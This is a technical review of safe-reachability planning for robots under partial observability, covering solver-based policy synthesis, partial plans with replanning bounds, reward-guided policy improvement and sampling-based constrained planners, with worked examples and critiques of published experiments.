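Wang and colleagues give the formula to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which can handle both the formula's logical choices and its arithmetic. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes how such solvers usually work. The solver fixes a few of the unknowns, and a specialised component checks whether these choices already contradict the formula. If they do, the solver records the combination as a *conflict* and never tries it again. It also tries to remove irrelevant choices from the conflict, because a conflict with fewer choices rules out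 more cases.

For example, suppose the solver sets the first action to *go left*. The collision probability is then 0.5, which exceeds the safety limit before the path reaches a goal belief. The solver can record the constraint that the first action is not *go left*, which removes every path that starts with that action.

### From one path to a policy

The algorithm repeats the following steps, starting with $k=0$:

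1. It asks the solver for a path that satisfies $\Phi_k$. If there is none, it increases $k$ by one and asks again, until $k$ exceeds the limit $h$ that the user has set.
2. It goes through the path from the last action back to the first. For each action, it computes the belief after every other possible reading and calls itself to find a valid policy from that belief.
3. If all these calls succeed, it combines their policies with the actions on the path and returns the result.
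4. If one of them fails after action $a_i$, the robot must not take that action at that point. The algorithm adds a constraint that blocks it and returns to the first step with the same $k$.

If the path's values are marked with a star, the blocking constraint is

$$\neg\Big(a_i=a_i^*\;\wedge\bigwedge_{m<i}(a_m=a_m^*\wedge o_m=o_m^*)\Big).$$

It excludes every path that has the same actions and readings before step $i$ and then the same action $a_i$. (The published version also lists the beliefs, but these follow from the start, the actions and the readings.)

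The robot with the cabinet needs eight solver calls if the solver happens to return the path with the glance first:

| Call | Search starts from | Actions allowed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the initial belief | 0 | no path |
| 2 | the initial belief | 1 | no path |
| 3 | the initial belief | 2 | glance, "cabinet", go right |
| 4 | the belief after a glance and "nothing" | 0 | no path |
| 5 | the belief after a glance and "nothing" | 1 | no path, so the algorithm blocks *glance* as the first action |
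| 6 | the initial belief | 2 | scan, "left blocked", go right |
| 7 | the belief after a scan and "right blocked" | 0 | no path |
| 8 | the belief after a scan and "right blocked" | 1 | go left |

The resulting policy is to scan and then take the passage that looks clear, with a collision probability of 0.1 after either reading. If the third call had returned a path with a scan, five calls would have been enough.

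If a valid policy with horizon $k$ exists, the algorithm finds one by the time it reaches $k$. It blocks an action only when some reading after that action leaves no valid policy in the remaining steps. A valid policy never takes such an action, so none of its paths is blocked. The solver can therefore always return another path until the algorithm succeeds. Each failure removes at least one of finitely many combinations, so the search must end.

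When $k$ increases, the algorithm removes its blocking constraints, because an action that was wrong with few steps left may be right with more. With three actions, the robot can glance, glance again if it sees nothing, and go left if it still sees nothing. The collision probability is then 0.08 / 0.58, or about 0.14.

In the 2018 pseudocode, the searches after other readings may use only the steps left within the current $k$, but in the thesis, Wang lets them use the full limit $h$. With $h=3$, the thesis version would accept the first path that includes a glance and return a policy that may take three actions, although a two-action policy exists. In that version, a failed branch also rules out the action at every horizon up to $h$, so removing the blocking constraint only causes repeated work.

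Both versions of the pseudocode need a small correction because they use the empty set to mean both "no policy" and "a policy with no actions". Taken literally, they would reject the right hand in the cup problem, because the negative reading already leads to a goal belief and requires no further action. The algorithm for partial plans later in the thesis distinguishes the two meanings.

### How many solver calls it takes

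With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ readings, each step multiplies the number of paths by up to $|A||O|$, so checking every path with a separate solver call takes on the order of

$$(|A||O|)^h=|A|^h\,|O|^h$$

calls. A candidate path in bounded policy synthesis already fixes the action at each step, so checking it only requires branching on the readings. A complete policy has at most $|O|^h$ paths. Wang and colleagues therefore put the number of calls at the order of

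$$I\,|O|^h,$$

where $I$ is the number of interactions between the part that proposes paths and the part that extends them into policies. They expect $I$ to be much smaller than $|A|^h$ in general, but they give no bound.

If the first path always extends to a policy, $I$ is small. It is large when many actions look promising on a lucky path but fail after an unlucky reading. A bad case is the robot at the two doors, which has no valid policy because its signals might keep alternating. If the robot instead has four equally good microphones, the solver can find a lucky path on which two signals agree and the robot opens a door, as long as at least three steps remain.

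To reject these paths, the algorithm has to consider all 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of first microphone, first signal and second microphone. In each case, a disagreeing second signal returns the robot to a belief of 0.5 with two fewer steps left, and the algorithm must show again that no valid policy exists. The number of calls therefore grows at least 32-fold with every two extra steps and is more than 30 trillion at horizon 20. For comparison, an exhaustive search would go through every way to listen, and the number of ways grows 64-fold with every two extra steps.

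The fixed-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, so no general method is likely to avoid such cases entirely. But some of the repetition here is avoidable, because the robot keeps returning to the same belief.

### What the robot's sensors do to the count

According to Wang's analysis, the method works well when the robot perceives nothing. There is then only one possible reading, so a path is a complete policy and the number of calls is on the order of $I$. In fact, the first path the solver finds is valid, so the algorithm needs at most one call for each horizon.

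However, the number of calls does not measure how much work the solver does in each one. A robot without a sensor still has $|A|^h$ action sequences to choose from, and the solver has to search them within a single call. Neither the 2018 paper nor the thesis bounds the time that one call takes.

At the other extreme, a robot with perfect perception observes its exact state, so the number of possible readings equals the number of states. Wang counts the states of a kitchen with 24 cells and four obstacles as

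$$\binom{24}{4}\times24=10{,}626\times24=255{,}024,$$

and concludes that the algorithm may have to check a huge number of paths. With a horizon of 20, $|O|^h$ would be about $10^{108}$.

That figure is far too high, because most readings are impossible at any given moment. If the obstacles don't move, the first reading shows one of 10,626 layouts. Each later move has only two possible results, since the robot either reaches the next cell or stays where it is. A policy with 20 moves therefore has at most 10,626 × $2^{20}$ paths, or about $10^{10}$. This is still too many to check one at a time, but the bound shows that the number of readings possible after each action matters more than the size of $O$.

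Wang and colleagues conclude that their method suits problems with many actions and few readings but would not scale to sensors with large or continuous ranges of readings, such as cameras.

### The kitchen experiment

In the 2018 experiment, the algorithm computed policies for a model of a PR2, a two-armed robot, in a kitchen divided into 24 cells. The robot starts at a known location, and its ten actions are the four moves, the four looks and a grasp with each hand. The horizon limit was 20, and the tests used one to four obstacles.

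Wang and colleagues estimated how many paths an exhaustive search would have to consider. The robot has four moves, which give no reading, and four looks, which each give one of two readings, so each step has at least $4 + 4 \times 2 = 12$ continuations. This count leaves out the two grasps, which the robot can use only near the cup. Twenty steps give $12^{20}$ paths, or about $4\times10^{21}$, which they report as roughly $10^{21}$. Their algorithm made about 120 solver calls in the largest test.

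The contrast is real but exaggerated. One solver call can search many paths, so the number of calls is not directly comparable to the number of paths. The estimate also assumes that the search runs to 20 steps, but the algorithm stops at the first horizon where it finds a valid policy. With two obstacles, the robot needs at least nine steps, and $12^9$ is about five billion. No one ran the exhaustive search. A simple program that drops a path as soon as its belief becomes unsafe would have been a better baseline.

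Each path of a finished policy requires at least one call, so a policy with seven two-way readings on every path would have 128 paths and require at least 128 calls. The largest test used fewer calls, so at least one path of its policy had no more than six such readings, including the one after the grasp. The method benefited because the robot could move around the kitchen without getting any new information.

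Wang and colleagues also tested *incremental solving*, which reuses results from earlier calls. Z3 keeps its constraints in a stack. The algorithm puts the belief updates at the bottom, since they remain true when $k$ grows, and the objective and the blocking constraints on top. To move to the next horizon, it removes only the top layer, so the solver keeps what it has derived from the updates. This was faster than starting each call from scratch.

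Even with incremental solving, the computation time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, and later tests with more obstacles exceeded the time limit. More obstacles enlarge the state space and require more steps, and the algorithm stores every branch of the policy separately. In 2021, Wang and colleagues themselves wrote that computing complete policies in advance provides a strong guarantee but is difficult to scale.

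These experiments compare the algorithm only with itself, with and without incremental solving, and not with a constrained or chance-constrained planner, although the main argument for the new objective is that it gives a better guarantee than those planners do. They also include no success or collision rates. Within the model, a valid policy is certain to meet the thresholds, so simulated runs would mostly test the software. The experiments don't show how often a constrained planner would collide or lose the cup in the same kitchen. As in the cup problem, that comparison might not favour the stricter objective.

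The kitchen is also hard to reconstruct because Wang and colleagues do not state the tolerances or the error rates of the moves and looks. These numbers greatly affect the difficulty. If the goal threshold were 0.8, as in the cup problem, the robot would have to be in the right place with probability above 0.8 / 0.85, or about 0.94, before it reached for the cup, because the right hand's success rate is 0.85.

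### When the limit is too short

The thesis adds a test with two obstacles in which Wang varied the horizon limit from 1 to 20 steps. No valid policy exists for limits below nine, and in that range the computation time rose rapidly with the limit. The time hardly changed for limits of nine or more.

The algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a policy, but to report that there is none, it has to reject every candidate path at every horizon up to the limit. A high limit therefore adds little computing time if the task is possible. If the task is impossible, computing time keeps growing with the limit, and the result doesn't rule out longer policies. This matters for safe-reachability objectives because a single misleading sequence of sensor readings can make a task impossible. A designer who gets no policy after hours of computing has to find out whether the tolerances are too strict, the sensor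 is unsuitable or the limit is too short.

### A trial on a physical robot

In Wang's office trial, a one-armed Fetch robot had to pick up a blue can from a table while avoiding a wet-floor sign and filing cabinets that could stand in different places.

The thesis shows one run in a series of photographs and reports that the algorithm produced a policy that achieves the objective. The trial demonstrates that the whole process, from estimating error rates to carrying out the policy, works on real hardware. It cannot test the probabilities, because one successful run is compatible with almost any success rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds more than 90% of the time would take 29 successful runs with no failures.

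### Dividing the work differently

Bounded policy synthesis uses the solver for the arithmetic of each path and handles the branching on readings outside the solver. Heck and colleagues divide the work in nearly the opposite way. Their solver chooses the policy, and a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards, evaluates it. The model checker can also evaluate a partly chosen policy. If even its best completion falls short of the required reward, the solver records those choices as a conflict.

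With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this method solved 262 of 372 test problems, while putting both the choices and the arithmetic in a single large formula solved 92. These problems require an average reward from policies with a fixed amount of memory, so the results do not carry over directly to a requirement on every path. But they suggest that bounded policy synthesis might also run faster if a dedicated routine computed the beliefs and the solver only chose the actions and readings.

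For tasks written in temporal logic, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) replaces the complete search with one built on POMCP, a planner that samples possible runs and spends more time on promising actions. The resulting planner looks for the policy with the highest success it can verify. It can return its best policy so far whenever the user stops it, whereas bounded policy synthesis can't return a policy until it has covered every reading.

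## Partial plans and the choice among valid policies

A complete policy covers every reading the robot might get, so bounded policy synthesis has to find a continuation even after long runs of false alarms that almost never happen. At a 2018 workshop, Wang et al. presented a faster method, in which the robot plans for some of the readings and works out the rest during execution if it has to. Bounded policy synthesis also returns the first valid policy it finds, which may be slow to carry out or take the robot through places its owner would prefer it to avoid. In 2019, Wang et al. added a reward and looked for the best valid policy.

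### Plans with gaps

A *partial plan* consists of a belief $b$, an action $a$, a set $O^p$ of covered readings, and a further partial plan $\gamma_o$ for each covered reading $o$. It is valid if every path through the covered readings satisfies the safe-reachability objective. If the robot gets any other reading, it has to plan again from its new belief.

The *replanning probability* is the probability that this happens at some point in the plan. For a plan that has ended at a goal belief it is zero. Otherwise,

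$$p(\gamma)=\sum_{o\in O^p}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,p(\gamma_o)+\sum_{o\notin O^p}\Pr(o\mid b,a).$$

The first sum covers runs that leave the plan later, and the second covers runs that leave it now. A complete policy has a replanning probability of zero. The user sets an upper bound on $p$, and the algorithm looks for a valid partial plan within that bound.

In the cabinet example, the robot could glance at the left passage and go right if it sees the cabinet. That reading has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a plan that covers only this path has a replanning probability of 0.7.

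### Why failure is no more likely than replanning

Every path inside a valid partial plan satisfies the objective, so a run can fail to satisfy it only after leaving the plan. The probability of failure is therefore at most the replanning probability.

Wang and colleagues prove this by induction on the length of the plan. Let $F(\gamma)$ be the probability of failure for a robot that starts with plan $\gamma$, and let $f_o$ be the probability of failure after an uncovered reading $o$. If the bound holds for each shorter plan $\gamma_o$, then

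$$F(\gamma)=\sum_{o\in O^p}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,F(\gamma_o)+\sum_{o\notin O^p}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,f_o\;\le\;p(\gamma),$$

because $F(\gamma_o)\le p(\gamma_o)$ and $f_o\le1$. In the published proof, $f_o$ is 1 if no valid partial plan exists after the reading and 0 if one does. This leaves out the possibility that the new plan is also partial and fails later. But the inequality only needs $f_o$ to be at most 1, so the bound covers the whole run, however often the robot replans.

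The actual failure rate can be anywhere between zero and the bound. If the robot with the cabinet may take only two actions and its glance shows nothing, it has one action left and neither passage is safe enough to take. It therefore fails in 70% of runs, which is exactly the replanning probability. If it may take three actions, it can glance again and then always has a passage to take, so the same plan never leads to failure.

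A partial plan weakens the goal requirement. With a replanning bound of 0.1, the robot reaches a goal belief in at least 90% of runs. If the goal tolerance is also 0.1, each of those beliefs gives the goal a probability above 0.9, so the robot is guaranteed to end in a goal state in more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs, compared with more than 90% under a complete policy.

### What the safety check covers

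Under the theorem alone, the robot could already be in an unsafe situation when it leaves its plan. With a bound of 0.3, for example, the robot at the storage area could grasp the cup with its left hand and plan only for the positive reading, since the negative one has probability 0.25. After a negative reading, its belief would assign probability 0.28 to a collision.

Wang and colleagues prevent this with a final check. For each action in the plan, the algorithm computes the belief after every uncovered reading and rejects the action if any of these beliefs is unsafe. It therefore rejects the left hand at every bound, and the robot uses the right hand as before.

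With this check, every belief on every path is safe until the robot reaches a goal belief or fails to find a new plan. The plan's validity makes covered beliefs safe, the check ensures that the belief just after an uncovered reading is safe, and the next plan goes through the same tests. If the model has a visit flag, averaging over final beliefs, as for a complete policy, also shows that the probability of any unsafe visit up to that point is below $\delta_2$.

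The check covers only one reading ahead, though. Suppose a robot drives onto a ramp and gets an uncovered reading that the surface is icy. It has not slipped yet, so its belief is safe and the plan passes. If every action on the ice, including braking, has a 50% chance of sending it over the edge, the next belief will be unsafe. The guarantee is useful where the robot can stop and wait, as in a kitchen where the chairs don't move. Elsewhere, the designer would need a stronger check that the robot can remain safe after each uncovered reading.

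Partial plans do not help with tasks that are impossible for safety reasons, because the check includes every reading with positive probability, however small. For instance, the kitchen robot with the bumper has no plan even at a bound of 0.9.

### How the algorithm builds a partial plan

Like bounded policy synthesis, the algorithm uses the constraint solver to find one successful path. It then works back from the path's last action. At each action, it first covers only the reading on that path. While the replanning probability is above the bound, it samples another reading in proportion to its probability and searches for a partial plan to follow it. If a search fails, the algorithm rejects the action and uses the solver to find a different path.

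The random draws can affect whether the search finds a plan. Suppose an action has three possible readings with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the robot can continue after the first two but not after the third. With a bound of 0.1, the algorithm covers the first reading and needs to cover one more. Three times in four it draws the second and accepts the action, which then fails in 5% of runs. Otherwise it draws the third and rejects the action. The search can therefore report that no plan exists even when one within the bound does.

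Wang and colleagues also point out that these draws don't depend on how important a reading is. A rare reading that calls for a quite different first action is likely to stay out of the partial plan until the robot receives it.

The algorithm also has to divide the bound among the readings. It first requires each branch to meet the full bound $\delta'$. If the plan after reading $o'$ has a lower replanning probability than that, the algorithm passes the unused part to the readings it has not covered yet:

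$$\delta'\;\leftarrow\;\delta'+\frac{\Pr(o'\mid b,a)\,\big(\delta'-p(\gamma_{o'})\big)}{R},$$

where $R$ is the total probability of the remaining readings. For example, suppose the bound is 0.1 and the algorithm finds a complete plan after a reading of probability 0.6. The other readings have a total probability of 0.4, so each of their plans may now have a replanning probability of 0.1 + 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.25. The overall probability is still at most 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

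Without this update, the plans cover more branches than the user asked for. In a kitchen with four obstacles, the update made planning two to five times faster at bounds of 0.1 to 0.3.

### Partial plans for the two doors

The robot at the two doors has no valid policy, because its signals might keep alternating, but it has partial plans. It must get two more signals for one door than for the other before it opens that door. The shortest partial plan covers a single path, in which the robot listens, gets a signal for the left door, listens again, gets the same signal and opens the left door. Two signals for the left door have probability 0.34, so the replanning probability is 0.66. Also covering the matching path for the right door reduces this to 0.32, the probability that the two signals disagree.

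A bound of 0.1 requires longer paths. Six paths end within four signals, and a plan that covers all of them has a replanning probability of $0.32^2=0.1024$, just above the bound. Adding one path with six signals lowers the probability to about 0.094, so seven paths are enough to guarantee a goal belief in more than 90% of runs.

If the robot leaves this plan, it can plan again from its current belief, provided enough steps remain. In the 2021 version of the algorithm, the step limit counts down during execution. Suppose the signals are tied and the robot has five actions left. It can listen up to four times and then open a door, and this plan would succeed with probability 0.8976. But the lowest possible replanning probability is 0.1024, so an algorithm that still applies a bound of 0.1 finds no plan and stops. A designer should loosen the bound near the end of a run so that the robot can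 still try an imperfect plan.

### Kitchen, Tag and a physical robot

Wang and colleagues compared partial plans with complete policies in a kitchen of 36 regions, with a limit of 30 steps. They also used *Tag*, a standard test problem in which a robot must find and tag an agent that moves away from it on a 29-cell grid. The robot knows its own position but sees the agent only when both are in the same cell. The times are averages over 50 runs, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

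| Problem | Replanning bound | Complete policy | Partial plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, four obstacles | 0.1 | finished | about 5 times faster |
| Kitchen, five obstacles | 0.1 | time-out | about 9 minutes |
| Kitchen, seven obstacles | 0.9 | time-out | finished |
| Tag | 0.1 | time-out | about 40 seconds |

The kitchen with seven obstacles has about 300 million states. Raising the bound made each planning call much faster and added few extra calls, so the total time fell. In Tag, the robot needed less than a second of computation per step.

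In these kitchen tests, the robot never failed, because it could always back out of a dead end. Wang and colleagues also disabled its move to the north, so that it would get stuck if it went south into a space with obstacles on three sides. At every bound, the success rate was above the guaranteed minimum. Even with a bound of 0.9, which guarantees success in only 10% of runs, the robot succeeded in at least 70%.

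That last result was to be expected, since the theorem applies to any simulation that follows the model. The 70% is more informative because it shows how much the bound can overstate the risk in this kitchen. But Wang and colleagues report computing times for the kitchen where the robot can always turn back and not for the one-way kitchen, so their tests do not show how much computing time a designer saves for a given drop in success.

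They also tried two bounds on the Fetch robot in the office, with a wet-floor sign and a file cabinet as obstacles. The robot could move only west, east and south. With a bound of 0.9, the robot saw nothing to the south, moved south and was then enclosed by the obstacles and a wall. It could not find a new plan, but it had not hit anything.

With a bound of 0.1, the plan had to cover the case where the robot ends up enclosed. The robot therefore went west first, although it had again seen nothing to the south. It then saw an obstacle to the south, moved west once more, found the way clear and picked up the can. The two runs show how the bound changes a robot's behaviour, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many runs succeeded or failed.

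### Reusing plans

The 2021 journal version by Wang and colleagues adds a cache. After the algorithm searches for a plan from a belief, it stores the result, even when no plan exists, and reuses it if the same belief comes up again. This avoids much of the repetition that the two-door problem causes.

The cache made the algorithm 2.5 times faster on average in the kitchen at a bound of 0.5, and 40% to 57% faster in spot checks at bounds from 0.6 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues also ran the new version on the Fetch robot, which reached a table in the lab while avoiding two cabinets.

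The pseudocode looks up a stored result by the belief alone. This can cause errors, because a belief with no plan within three steps may have one within five, and a plan that meets a bound of 0.4 may not meet a bound of 0.1. An implementation should store the step limit and the bound with each result.

The cache also cut the average time in Tag at a bound of 0.4 from 658 to 254 seconds. These times are hard to reconcile with the 40 seconds at a bound of 0.1, since a looser bound should make the problem easier. Wang and colleagues report both figures without explaining the difference.

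### Choosing among valid policies by reward

A safe-reachability objective treats all valid policies as equally good. In the office, the robot might drive through two areas marked with red tape under one valid policy and go around them under another. Wang et al. therefore add a reward $r(s,a)$ for each state and action, and look for the valid policy with the highest expected total reward within $h$ steps.

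An exact solution would compare policies at every belief in the goal-constrained belief space, which is usually too large. *Point-based policy synthesis* instead works on the beliefs that the current policy visits:

1. Bounded policy synthesis finds a valid policy.
2. The algorithm computes the expected reward of each plan in the policy, where a plan is the part of the tree below a given belief.
3. At each visited belief, it considers every action. For each reading that might follow, it computes the new belief and picks the most rewarding existing plan that is valid from there. If no existing plan is valid, it calls bounded policy synthesis to look for a new one within the steps left. If that also fails, it rules out the action.
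4. It keeps the most rewarding of the remaining actions at each belief. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the average improvement is no more than a small threshold.

The calculation in step 2 starts at the ends of the tree. For a plan $\gamma$ with first action $a$ and a following plan $\gamma_o$ for each reading, the expected reward from state $s$ is

$$\alpha_\gamma(s)=r(s,a)+\sum_o\sum_{s'}Z(s',a,o)\,T(s,a,s')\,\alpha_{\gamma_o}(s').$$

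The reward of the same plan from any belief $b$ is then the weighted average $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_\gamma(s)$. Evaluating a plan from a new belief therefore takes little computation, and ordinary point-based solvers use the same calculation. Wang et al. add the test for validity, which is necessary because a plan that is valid from one belief may be invalid from another.

In the cup problem, for example, the algorithm starts with the right hand and rules out the left, although using the left would yield more reward.

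Each new policy is valid because the algorithm builds it only from valid plans. Its reward is at least as high as before at every belief the old policy visited, since the old action with its old continuations is always among the options. The user can therefore stop after any round and still have a valid policy. (The pseudocode limits the length of new plans but not of the ones it reuses, so an implementation also has to check that the whole policy fits the step limit.)

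### How far the result can be from the best

The algorithm can stop at a policy that is far from the best. Suppose the robot at the two doors may take three actions and that calling for help counts as reaching the goal. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, opening the wrong door or calling for help gives 0, and each signal reduces the reward by 1.

The solver first finds the shortest valid policy, which is to call for help at once. The algorithm then considers listening first. After either signal, the robot's belief in one door is 0.8, and the existing plan of calling for help is valid from there, so listening appears to be worth −1. Opening a door straight away is not valid, so the algorithm finds no improvement and stops with a reward of zero.

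A better valid policy is to listen twice, open the door if the signals agree, and call for help if they don't. Both signals are correct with probability 0.64, so this policy earns 0.64 × 10 − 2 = 4.4. The algorithm never finds this policy because it searches for new plans only when no existing plan is valid, and some existing plan is always valid when calling for help is an option.

Wang et al. give an upper limit on the loss. Write $V_\pi(b)$ for the expected reward of the final policy from belief $b$, $V_G^*(b)$ for that of the best valid policy, and $V^*(b)$ for that of the best policy of any kind. Then

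$$V_G^*(b_0)-V_\pi(b_0)\;\le\;h\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,d+\max_{b\in B_\pi}\big(V^*(b)-V_\pi(b)\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step and $B_\pi$ is the set of beliefs that the policy visits. The number $d$ is the largest distance from any belief in the goal-constrained space to the nearest belief in $B_\pi$. They point out that $d$ shrinks towards zero as the algorithm visits more beliefs. In the two-door example, however, the algorithm stops before it visits any.

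The bound is correct but gives little information about the algorithm. The initial belief $b_0$ belongs to $B_\pi$, and the best valid policy cannot have a higher expected reward than the best unrestricted policy. So the second term alone is at least as large as the loss, and the first term only makes the bound looser. A designer can run a solver without the safe-reachability requirement. If that solver finds the best unrestricted policy, the difference between that policy's expected reward at $b_0$ and that of the algorithm's policy is an upper bound on the loss.

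### Results with a reward

Wang et al. tested the method with and without the calls that look for new plans. In the kitchen, every action had a cost of 1 and being in a marked region had a cost of 10. In Tag, the goal threshold was the probability with which the robot could tag the agent, and no state was unsafe.

| Problem | Reward with new plans | Reward without | Time with new plans (s) | Time without (s) | Beliefs visited, with and without |
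|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, one obstacle | −9.35 | −9.35 | 18 | 10 | 147, 94 |
| Kitchen, two obstacles | −13.04 | −24.30 | 347 | 34 | 396, 73 |
| Kitchen, three obstacles | −16.88 | −31.80 | 3,612 | 290 | 474, 64 |
| Tag, threshold 0.5 | −6.99 | −9.07 | 509 | 21 | 370, 109 |
| Tag, threshold 0.6 | −6.87 | −9.11 | 1,133 | 22 | 811, 107 |

Looking for new plans made no difference in the easiest kitchen or in a large one elsewhere. With two obstacles, it saved about 11 points, roughly the penalty for one visit to a marked region, but took about ten times as long. With three obstacles, the computation took an hour. The method using partial plans could handle seven obstacles, but it did not take the reward into account.

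In the Tag results, the algorithm earned slightly less reward at a threshold of 0.5 (−6.99) than at 0.6 (−6.87). Every policy that is valid at 0.6 is also valid at 0.5, so the best achievable reward at 0.5 cannot be lower. Unless the difference is sampling error, the algorithm missed a better policy at 0.5 that it found under the stricter requirement.

The computing times also help to interpret the earlier Tag test. The runs without new plans started from a complete valid policy and finished in about 22 seconds, but in the 2018 comparison the complete method could not solve Tag in 1,800 seconds. The step limits differed (30 and 100), and Wang and colleagues do not state the goal threshold they used. A higher threshold would explain the difference, and the advantage of partial plans in Tag would then depend heavily on the threshold.

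Wang et al. also ran SARSOP, a standard solver that maximises reward, on Tag. Its policy earned −6.02, but they report that it visited only beliefs in which the probability of tagging the agent was at most 0.539, so it fails a threshold of 0.6. If SARSOP's policy is close to the best and both methods count rewards in the same way, the valid policy at 0.6 is within about 0.85 of the best valid one. This comparison covers only the goal requirement. There is no similar test against a constrained or chance-constrained planner in the kitchen, where safety matters.

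The Fetch robot drove through both taped areas on the way to the can when it followed the policy from bounded policy synthesis, and avoided them when it followed the one from point-based policy synthesis. Wang et al. repeated the experiment ten times, and in one run the tracking cameras missed the wet-floor sign and the robot entered an unsafe state. They write that the probability of this is still below the threshold because of the method's guarantee. That claim depends on the model, and the ten runs can't confirm it, because one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% at the 95% confidence level.

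### Sampling runs instead of solving constraints

Both extensions still rely on the constraint solver, which takes up most of the running time. In *Monte-Carlo Policy Synthesis in POMDPs with Quantitative and Qualitative Objectives* (2019), Newaz, Chaudhuri and Kavraki replaced it with random sampling. Their method simulates runs to look for a policy with high reward and uses *statistical model checking*, which accepts that a requirement is met when enough samples support it at a chosen confidence level.

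No finite number of simulated runs can show that every path succeeds. If 3,000 independent runs of a fixed policy all satisfy the objective, the designer can be 95% confident that the failing paths have a total probability below about 0.1%. This resembles a replanning bound of 0.001, except that the samples may also have been misleading. A failing path with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in the sample, but it would still make the policy invalid under the original definition.

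*Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) also uses sampling, but for a wider class of tasks. A designer writes the task in a temporal logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities on the belief, such as "the probability of a collision is below 0.2". The conditions for safe beliefs and goal beliefs have this form. A finite automaton tracks which parts of the task are complete, so completing the task means reaching a final state of the automaton.

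The planner then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many runs and concentrates on the promising actions. The search converges in probability to the optimal policy, so a long enough search is very likely to come close to it. The policy may still be invalid when the search stops, and if no valid policy exists, even the optimal one will fail on some paths.

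## Large problems, approximate beliefs and uncertain models

A robot that measures distances with a laser has a continuous range of possible readings and positions, so it cannot list every branch of a policy or store its exact belief. Planners for such robots work with samples, and each planner weakens the every-path requirement in a different way. They also compute beliefs from a model with estimated error rates, and errors in those estimates matter most on rare paths.

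### Samples instead of complete trees

A simulated robot almost never gets the same continuous reading twice, so a search that adds a branch for every new reading builds a tree that is very wide but only one step deep. Many searches therefore use *progressive widening*. After $n$ visits to an action, they add another reading only if the action has at most $kn^\alpha$ readings so far, where the designer chooses $k$ and an exponent $\alpha$ below 1. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, 10,000 visits produce about 100 branches, and the search never explores the other possible readings.

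The belief needs an approximation as well, because a probability density over continuous positions usually has no formula that a robot can update. A *particle filter* represents the belief by $N$ sampled states, called particles. The filter moves each particle according to the action and separately sampled noise. When a reading arrives, the filter weights each particle by the probability of that reading in the particle's state, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. The share of particles in the unsafe region estimates the probability of being unsafe.

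That estimate can fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true probability of being unsafe is 0.22 and the limit is 0.2. With 500 independent particles, fewer than 100 will be unsafe about 13% of the time, and the planner will accept the belief. It will also reject a belief with a true probability of 0.19 about 30% of the time. If the true probability is 0.001, about 61% of such samples will contain no unsafe particles, so a planner that accepts only beliefs without any unsafe particle still accepts some risk.

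A normal distribution is easier to store because it needs only a mean and a covariance. *PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) uses this form to plan around obstacles, and limits the probability of being unsafe separately at each time step. Its model has random motion but no sensor readings, so each plan produces a single sequence of distributions, and the limit applies to the probability averaged over all runs.

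### Searching through safe beliefs only

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, come closest to the requirement on every path. Their planner maximises a reward, and it requires with probability 1 that

$$u(b_i^-)\le\delta_2\quad\text{and}\quad u(b_i)\le\delta_2\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,L.$$

Here $u(b)$ is again the probability that belief $b$ assigns to unsafe states, $b_i^-$ is the predicted belief just before the $i$-th reading, and $L$ is the number of steps in the plan. The initial belief must pass the same test. The condition on $b_i$ matches the safety half of a safe-reachability objective, except that the inequality is not strict and "probability 1" ignores sets of readings with total probability zero. There is no goal threshold, so the reward has to guide the robot to the goal.

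The two researchers introduced this type of constraint in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*. The constraint also works with other functions of the belief, such as one that measures how deep into an obstacle the robot might go, or one that measures how much information an exploring robot gains. They discuss the second function in *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (2023).

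The planner builds its tree by simulating runs. Whenever it creates a new belief, it checks both conditions. If either fails, the planner deletes the action that led to that belief and subtracts that action's rewards from the estimates higher up the tree. The tree therefore contains only actions whose sampled beliefs have all been safe, and the user can stop the search at any time.

This protects the robot only against readings that the search has sampled. If the readings that make an action unsafe have total probability $q$, the search misses all of them in $m$ independent samples with probability $(1-q)^m$. In the cup problem, $q=0.25$ for the left hand, so the search misses them 24% of the time with five samples and about 1% of the time with 15. If $q=0.001$, the search needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of rejecting the action. With the square-root rule for adding branches,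 that takes about nine million visits.

The planner therefore becomes stricter the longer it runs. In the limit, it deletes every action with any chance of producing an unsafe belief. If a force sensor had normally distributed noise, the planner would delete every action with any collision risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman assume that the starting position and the motion noise are bounded, so that some actions carry no risk. They also prove that a variant of the search converges to the best value under the constraint, with a probability of error that shrinks exponentially in a power of the number of visits.

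### What the sampled checks achieved

In one test, a robot has to bump a puck into a goal while both stay away from the edges. Each row below comes from 20 runs, and the planner ran 1,500 simulations before each action.

| Required probability of being safe | Check on predicted beliefs | Runs without a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0% | 100% |
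| 0.3 | yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |

The check on predicted beliefs would be redundant if the planner could check every reading, because a predicted belief is the average of the beliefs that may follow it. In practice the check made a large difference. Without it, a planner that allowed no unsafe particle after any sampled reading still collided in 80% of runs. A reading gives more weight to particles consistent with it, so a few sampled readings can miss the unsafe particles, whereas the predicted belief contains them all. But the average can be safe even when some readings are not, and the left hand would pass this check with 0.10.

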